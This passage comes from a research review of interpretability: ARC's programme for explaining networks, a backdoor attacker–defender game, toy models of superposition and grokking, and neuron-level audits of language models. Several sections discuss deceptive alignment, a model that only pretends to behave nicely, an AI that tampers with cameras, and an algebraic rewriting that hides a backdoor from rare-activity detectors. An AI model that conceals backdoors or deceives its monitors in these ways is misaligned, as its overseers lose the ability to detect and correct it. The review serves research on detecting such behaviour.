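The reason to watch training is that the finished weights may not be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that if somebody deliberately obfuscated a model's weights, standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. It also says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". The fourth link of the argument concerns working tools, but ARC's programme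 has so far supplied only a research plan.

### Objections from a former member

After more than a year of working on ARC's programme, Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, put the chance that the full programme would succeed at about zero. His colleagues usually said 10–20%. His biggest worry was what ARC calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts did, and the network contains no deeper reason. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they can also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, they will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi could see no principled way to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation.

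An explanation can also go too deep. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having any theory that connects them. A program that searches for the best explanation of both facts might use up its time working out a theory of gravity that the model doesn't have, and never reach anything relevant to deception. Explanations in terms of goals can also fail to show how an AI achieves those goals. Suppose an AI is assigned to guard a diamond, and the cameras show the diamond in place. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the images, but it fits an AI that tampers with the cameras as well as it fits one that protects the diamond.

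Matolcsi also offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the no-coincidence principle itself. The conjecture holds that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it.

In a 2026 comment on the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain every purely computational fact about a network, such as how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen. Only facts about the outside data count as brute facts, and ARC prefers simple ones. "This model always behaves nicely" would be a poor choice because it is about as complicated as the model itself, whereas "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model.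 ARC also doesn't need to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation, because a single explanation about as large as the network should cover them all.

This is a good answer to the worry about pretence, at least in outline, and it makes the programme both easier to refute and more ambitious. The researcher concedes that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and that this question has received little attention.

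### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender who only wants to detect an odd behaviour may not need a full explanation of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that give yes-or-no answers and belong to a fixed class, such as decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
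2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which it is.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs. Detection here means recognising the trigger when it arrives, which is easier than finding it in advance by studying the model. The order of moves matters because, if the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could make f the odd function and f* the normal one, and in some classes the defender could then do no better than guess.

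If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the class is. This is measured by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best defender's error rate is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% that anyone can achieve by guessing. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, d × ε is 0.001. To achieve this error rate, the defender takes many small samples of the function's answers, learns a new function from each sample and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. A rare exception seldom turns up in a small sample, so most of the new functions follow the general rule. If the vote differs from the original function's answer, the defender flags the input.

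The method fails when ε is about 1/d or larger. The random colour table from earlier shows why, because if every pattern of entries is possible, changing one entry only produces another ordinary table. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that could fit tens of thousands of random labels, which suggests that the networks' VC dimension is at least that high. The guarantee would then cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in tens of thousands.

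The voting method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders who must finish in polynomial time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it in the vote and finish in time. But in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same random function, they construct a class that is easy to defend but that no fast algorithm can learn.

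Decision trees provide a more natural example of a defence that takes little compute. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after k checks receives 1 in 2^k of them. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f* can differ from f on at most one input in 2^40, about a trillion. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 checks deep in f or in f*, because otherwise the two would differ on too many inputs. In f, a random input reaches such a leaf less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf 20 or more checks deep, which takes one run of the tree and no learning.

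No such defence works for every class. Cryptographic work proves, under standard assumptions, that for small circuits in general, some planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient method.

### Would ordinary training produce such a function?

The impossibility proof requires an attacker who deliberately hides the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. An ordinary loss function doesn't reward a network for hiding how it works, so training doesn't push the weights towards concealment unless developers train the model against the detector. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that tools can find every possible mechanism, but it doesn't show that training produces undetectable ones.

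Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, simply because its computation is tangled. A formula discovered by Thomas Read shows that ordinary algebra is enough to hide a backdoor from some detectors. The original formula, f, takes 31 input bits and outputs 1 exactly when the last two are both 1. A backdoored formula, f*, gives the same output on every input but one. The obvious way to write f* includes a part that is active on only about one input in a billion, which a detector could watch for. Read rewrote f* so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, and no individual gate does anything unusual on the trigger input. A defender might be able to undo the rewriting, but it defeats a tool that looks for rare activity one gate at a time.

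The positive results don't carry over directly to trained behaviour either. The game's trigger is random, whereas what triggers a learned behaviour depends on the training data and the network's design. This matters for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. The voting defence relearns the function from samples, but a similar learning process produced the deceptive model, so the new functions might be deceptive too. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine the mechanism, as the depth test does, but they had few examples of such defences. They also point out that developers have the training data and can observe the whole training process, an advantage the game leaves out.

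### Could people understand the explanation?

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, which neither ARC's programme nor the game requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", ideas that matter to the computation but that nobody can translate into human terms.

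Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the principle. They compare it to the universality of computers, any of which can in theory simulate any other, but they do not define the relevant class of systems.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) takes the opposite view. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather and other complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, they argue, a vastly smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

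This is convincing about explanations of a whole model, but not of a single behaviour. A model may need terabytes because it has learned a huge number of separate things, but the rule for closing brackets might still fit in a paragraph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related argument that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but useless for guaranteeing its safety.

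Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument that much of a model's complexity deals with edge cases that no simple rule covers, so a compressed explanation will leave out the cases where risks often arise. This agrees with Feldman's theorem about long-tailed data. Their remaining evidence is a list of interpretability methods that had disappointed by early 2025. The list shows that those methods had serious faults, but a method can fail even when a good explanation exists.

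They still recommend studying what goes on inside models, but through representation engineering, which detects and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing each step of the computation. The depth test for decision trees similarly catches the trigger with a single number, without any account of how the tree reaches its other answers. In such cases the fourth link does not depend on the third.

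## Toy networks that store rules, rare features and single examples

Theory leaves open which mechanisms ordinary training produces. In toy networks, researchers can look inside and check.

### Features that share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then restore it. Each number in the list x stands for a feature. It is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix of weights, W, to get a shorter list, and then uses the same weights to recover the original:

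x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature has its own column in W, which gives its direction in the narrow layer. The loss multiplies each feature's squared error by the feature's importance, I:

loss = sum of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

In one experiment the network had five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90% it stored all five, in directions arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

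The pentagon works because ReLU removes most of the interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while directions further apart overlap by −0.81. Suppose the offsets are zero and only the first feature is present, at full strength. Its own output is 1, its two neighbours' outputs are 0.31 when they should be 0, and ReLU turns the other two from −0.81 into 0. A slightly negative offset can also remove the false 0.31s, though it lowers the correct output. The errors are larger when two features that are not neighbours occur together. Each of them then has an output of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has an output of 0.62. At 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs contain two or more features, so such errors are rare enough to be tolerable.

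When a network has only one dimension for two features, whether it stores both depends on how often they occur and how important each one is. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, and the second is r times as important as the first. If the network drops the second feature, its best option is to always output that feature's average value, which gives a loss of r(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the loss is (1 + r)p²/6. With r = 0.1, storing both gives the lower loss at p = 10% (0.0018 against 0.0031), but dropping the second does at p = 30% (0.0078 against 0.0165). If the second feature is much more important than the first, the network can use the dimension for the second alone. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between these three outcomes, as calculations of this kind predict.

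By the same arithmetic, a feature's rarity doesn't count against storing it. Suppose the first feature has frequency p₁ and the second a much lower frequency p₂. Dropping the second adds about r × p₂/3 to the loss, and sharing adds (1 + r) × p₁ × p₂/6. Both amounts are proportional to p₂, so it cancels when they are compared, and the better option depends on how often the first feature interferes with the second.

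In practice, weight decay can still exclude rare features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar networks on features whose frequencies varied, in many runs according to a power law. With strong weight decay, a network with m dimensions stored only about the m most common features. With weak decay, or with a modified version that pushed each feature's direction towards a length of 1, it stored nearly all of them with some overlap. Suppose a network has 39 dimensions and there are 1,000 features, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Storing only the 39 most common features would miss about 43% of all feature occurrences, while storing all 1,000 would miss none completely but add some interference to each reading. Common features also tended to get longer directions with smaller overlaps, so the rare ones were represented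 with the most noise and would be the hardest for a tool to pick out.

### Single examples stored as features

These networks saw new random inputs at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of examples instead. The examples had 10,000 features, each present 0.1% of the time. The network usually had only two hidden dimensions, so that the results could fit on a flat plot.

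When the training set was small, the plotted feature directions were a shapeless scatter, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had given each example its own direction, as if it were a feature. Superposition suits this very well because each input is exactly one example, so two examples never occur together and interfere. Henighan and colleagues suggest that language models might store memorised text in a similar way. With a large training set, the features formed the regular shape instead, with five real features in a pentagon and the other 9,995 largely ignored by the network.

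The training set sizes at which this happened are uncertain. In the original experiment, the network stored single examples when trained on up to about 700 of them, and features when trained on about 5,000 or more. Between those sizes the results were confusing, and more data made the network worse on new inputs before making it better. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the overall pattern but found the two boundaries at about 100 and 20,000, and nobody could explain the difference.

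Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later traced the confusing stretch to training runs that had failed to find the best solution. With a wider choice of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and general features did better only beyond that. At the original sparsity, each feature would have appeared about 500 times in a dataset of that size. From about 1,000 examples upwards, the memorising solution began to store clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones, so there was no sharp line between an exception and a rule.

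Jermyn earlier found that networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. The correction suggests that this figure reflects which solution training happened to reach, not which had the lower loss. Either way, the network needed far more than two or three supporting episodes before it stored a shared pattern instead of a list of examples.

Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The repeated example got its own direction in the network alongside four general features, displacing the fifth. Each general feature had appeared about 30 times, so five identical examples outweighed about 30 varied ones. Examples that appeared only two or three times had no such effect.

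Marius Hobbhahn reproduced most of the main findings in other toy settings, and suspects in *More findings on memorization and double descent* that understanding memorisation better could help to detect backdoors. This hope is reasonable because the memorised examples formed a very clean pattern. However, only someone who had the training examples and thought of plotting them would have seen it, while anyone who looked for features would have seen the scatter.

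### Sharing a neuron by accident

A neuron can also come to represent two features even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied such networks. The random initial weights make one neuron respond more strongly than the others to a given feature. If training penalises activity, this lead grows until that neuron alone represents the feature. When the same neuron leads for two unrelated features, it can end up representing both, which Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity.

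With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. In about half of these collisions, both features push the neuron in the same direction, so they interfere and training separates them. In the other half, one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down, so the network can tell them apart and training does not separate them. That leaves about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

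These pairings came from the starting weights. Training never favoured them, but they persisted because they caused no errors when each input contained only one feature, as in this experiment. If the two features often occurred together, sharing would cause errors and training would separate them. Incidental sharing is therefore most likely between features that rarely occur together, which in language would include many rare features.

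### A rule that replaced memorised answers

Sometimes a network memorises its training data first and learns the rule much later. In this pattern, called grokking, accuracy on the training data reaches 100% early, while accuracy on new cases stays low for thousands of steps and then rises sharply. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) produced grokking in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder on division by 113 (addition modulo 113), so 50 + 80 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

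Activations throughout the network rose and fell in waves as the input numbers increased, which was the first clue to the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and found that only five frequencies mattered. For each one, the network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency 14, every step of 1 moves 14/113 of a full turn, so 50 sits at 0.195 of a turn and 80 at 0.912. Adding the two angles gives 1.106 turns, which is the same position as 0.106, where 17 sits.

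The network adds the angles using trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the score is highest when the two match. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. Those wrong answers differ from circle to circle, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

Several tests confirmed this account. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency, and replacing each of them with a short formula raised the loss by only 3%. The whole optimistic argument holds for this network, because the behaviour is consistent, the mechanism is far shorter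 than a table of sums, and people found it.

Knowing the mechanism also let researchers watch the rule form. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network fitted its training pairs without using the five frequencies, so it was relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, so the rule was already taking over. Accuracy on new pairs was still low because the memorised answers were interfering with the rule. Between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

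Without weight decay or some similar restraint, these networks never grokked. The pressure to get training examples right could not have completed the switch from memorising to the rule by itself, because the memorised answers were already right. The networks switched because the rule fit the same examples with smaller weights.

The researchers were also lucky in their choice of transform. Networks grok multiplication modulo a prime too, but the usual Fourier transform shows a jumble of all frequencies, and earlier work suggested a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mechanism is compact and that the jumble came from the transform. Every non-zero remainder is a power of one suitable number, so remainders can be multiplied by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third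 in this list, so their product is the fifth entry, which is 5 (12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7). Under a transform that puts the remainders in this order, only a few frequencies stand out and the neurons fall into clear groups.

### A rule and memorised noise in one network

A network that learns a rule doesn't always lose what it has memorised. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 sums and replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones. With 80% replaced, the training set had about 1,300 right answers and 5,100 wrong ones. Wide enough networks fitted them all, but did much worse on new sums.

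Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, even after training with 80% noise. The discarded part of the weights could still reproduce most of the wrong training answers, but was of little use on new sums. The network had learned correct addition from mostly wrong data, but it had also fitted the noise, so anyone judging it by its outputs would have concluded that it had failed to learn the rule.

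Using this filter requires already knowing that frequencies matter for addition. Liu and Lu also tried a general method that keeps only the neurons with the largest possible effects on the output. It improved accuracy much less, because the rule was spread across many neurons that also carried memorised noise. Nobody has an equivalent of the Fourier filter for most behaviours of a language model.

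The experiment also complicates the claim that networks learn exceptions late. At the start of training, the networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and so did a network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu explain that wrongly labelled examples can have larger individual gradients when each step uses the whole training set. The effect is small, but it means a developer can't count on stopping training before the network starts learning wrong answers.

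### Different algorithms for the same sums

Even with clean data, networks that get every sum right can work in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that moves information between positions in the text. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant, the network learned another method, the Pizza.

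An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 11 and 1, 10 and 2, or 8 and 4, which all add up to 12, this midpoint lies on the vertical line through 12 and 6. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. The network therefore combines several circles. In one case, a single circle gave an accuracy of 33%, and three gave 91%.

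Both kinds of network reach perfect accuracy, but only a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. For single circles taken from one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula only 75%. Which method emerged depended on the network's width and on how much of the attention mechanism remained, with a sharp boundary between the two methods.

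Neither method was typical. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles at all. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks used lines, looping curves and other shapes, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. These shares depend on the range of designs they tried. Still, addition modulo a small number is a very simple task, and most of the successful networks solved it in ways nobody had yet explained.

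Some of this variety may be superficial. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that, in the two accounts, the Pizza and the Clock differ in a single step, where the Pizza adds the two positions and the Clock adds their angles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate belongs to all the sets. Whether two networks share a mechanism can therefore depend on how much detail the description includes.

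Even the explanation of the Pizza algorithm had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked what one layer does by running it on every possible input. This was easy with only 3,481 input pairs, but the resulting table doesn't explain how the layer works, and nobody could make such a table for a language model.

### The same picture with different internals

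Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs match on every input. Each network produces one picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so anyone can see what the neuron contributes.

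Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users picked pictures they liked and a program mutated and recombined the networks behind them over many generations. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in a standard layered form, without changing what it computed, and used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

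Neurons in the Picbreeder network tended to show coherent parts of the image, whereas those in the trained network showed disorganised patches. Changing a weight in the Picbreeder network could open or close the mouth, but in the trained network it tended to wreck the picture. A Picbreeder butterfly gave a similar result. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that the trained copy drew a symmetrical butterfly, but its neurons did not reflect that symmetry.

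Kumar and colleagues call such internals fractured, because several separate pieces do a job that one could have done, and entangled, because changing one thing, such as a person's hair colour, also changes something unrelated, such as the leaves in the background. They compare this to badly organised software full of copied code. The two networks behaved identically but only one had a tidy mechanism, which is direct evidence against inferring a compact mechanism from consistent behaviour.

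The comparison has limits. Kumar and colleagues blame training a fixed network towards a single fixed target, rather than gradient descent as such, and they only hypothesise that their findings extend to large models. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) replies that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to such tasks, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. If so, how disorganised a solution is depends partly on the network's design, though a developer who picks a design for other reasons will probably miss that range.

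*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human users. A skull network from this process was less fractured internally than the trained copy, but no part of it corresponded neatly to opening a mouth or an eye. So the way a network reaches its solution seems to matter, and having people choose may matter too.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that the difference matters when someone intervenes on the network, since two networks can give the same outputs on all ordinary data and still react differently to an internal change. Further training is one such change. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares networks with identical outputs and reports that the well-organised ones retain old abilities better while learning new ones.

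### From small networks to large ones

A toy network is enough to refute a guarantee. If training can produce a fractured mechanism in a network that draws one skull, then a consistent behaviour need not have a compact mechanism. The numbers from toy networks are much harder to apply to language models. The crossover at 500,000 examples depends on the sparsity and on having two dimensions, and we shouldn't expect 34% of a language model's mechanisms to be circular. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what their results imply for real networks.

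A network's small size can also affect the results. Anthropic's researchers think the confusing transition between memorised examples and general features arose because training is difficult in so few dimensions, and they expect much less of it in realistic models. Toy networks are also unusually easy to interpret. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work even though their network had one task and one main mechanism, and they could draw on existing mathematics. Their success is only weak evidence that people could interpret thousands of overlapping mechanisms.

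Toy results are more useful when they lead to predictions that can be tested elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides one such test for the circles of modular addition. It found the same trigonometric method in a small image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, so the method is not limited to transformers that read symbols.

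Liu and colleagues also compared their toy model with four families of openly available language models. If a model stores all its features with overlaps, the loss due to interference should halve each time the number of dimensions doubles. The language models roughly followed this pattern. The agreement is encouraging, but loss could fall at this rate for other reasons. Researchers disagree about how much real models rely on superposition, and only measurements inside the models can settle the question.

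## Measurements of how readable language models are

Researchers have studied the readability of full-sized language models mainly one neuron at a time. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to it. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains thousands of neurons and processes each token separately.

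In many current models, each of these neurons calculates two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them. One acts as a gate, and the other can be positive or negative. If the gate value is 1.8 and the other number is −3, the activation is −5.4, and the neuron adds −5.4 times its fixed output vector to the residual stream. A positive activation would change the stream in the opposite direction, so the two signs can serve different functions. Researchers who count the signs separately call them the neuron's two poles.

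### How many jobs a neuron has

Early evidence was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, the models represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to a broader property, such as whether a text is Python code. But Gurnee and colleagues had no method to show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one thing.

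Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a much more optimistic estimate in October 2026, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its loosest measure. The new audits used better tools as well as a newer model, so the comparison can't show how much the models have changed.

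The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool assigned it unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication for reasons like these. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several AI agents to explain neurons, divides jobs more finely. It might split one neuron into "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", so counting its divisions would give more jobs for the same neurons.

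### Why unlike things share a neuron

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each new function is related to something the neuron already did, whereas superposition pairs features because they seldom interfere, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other.

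This makes neurons easier to understand, but it doesn't always make their descriptions short. No simple rule covers both "iy" and "do it yourself", so a full description has to list the steps between them. Such descriptions can also explain too much, because almost any two things can be connected with enough steps. Cammarata's strongest evidence therefore comes from watching neurons develop during training, which shows whether the steps happened.

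The essay also reinterprets the early evidence for superposition from the image-recognition network InceptionV1. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form. Another neuron responded to both cars and cats. According to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share.

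Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

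The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues mixed unrelated features when they lacked the capacity to represent each one separately. Those features were independent of one another, so there were no broader categories for a small network to represent instead. Photographs and language contain many such categories, which may be why a real network can save capacity without mixing unrelated things.

The retraining experiment is encouraging for interpretability, but it is evidence against the idea that training pressure guarantees it. Both designs learned from the same images, yet only one had a readable last layer, because of choices that developers had made for other reasons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspect that design affects readability in language models too. They suggest that gated neurons may let a model represent more features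 while keeping few neurons active at once. If so, a future design could make models harder to read even if the training objective stayed the same.

Researchers still disagree about how much superposition remains. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Anthropic's Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

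### Testing neurons by their effects

A neuron's example texts can share a clear pattern even when the neuron has little effect on the model, so tests that change neurons' activations are more informative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each MLP block into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

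They then studied each neuron's role in the network by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

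- **Detection:** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
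- **Writing:** Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most convincing of these tests, because a description can pass only if it captures something the rest of the network uses. Detection is an easier test than a 95% score suggests. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would usually flag the one where the neuron fires, but would also flag about 50 where it doesn't. The description would summarize the neuron well but would be a poor way to predict when it fires in ordinary text.

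Another test asks how few neurons can account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, it should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then chose a set of neurons as the candidate circuit, replaced all the others with their average activations, and calculated how much of the preference was left:

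faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no circuit) / (preference of the full model − preference with no circuit)

If the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, by 3.6 in the circuit alone and by 0 when every neuron is set to its average value, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, leaving the others unchanged, to see whether any of the 4-point lead remained.

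A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Earlier work had suggested that researchers needed sparse autoencoders to find circuits this small. Arora and colleagues found that the earlier work had measured the MLP block's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. Using those activations, along with a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, made neuron circuits as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

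They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But changing the group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had sensible descriptions.

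These results cover simple behaviour that the researchers chose in advance, using sentences built from templates. Even so, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on texts about the Gospels, the fourth of which is traditionally attributed to John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not include the name.

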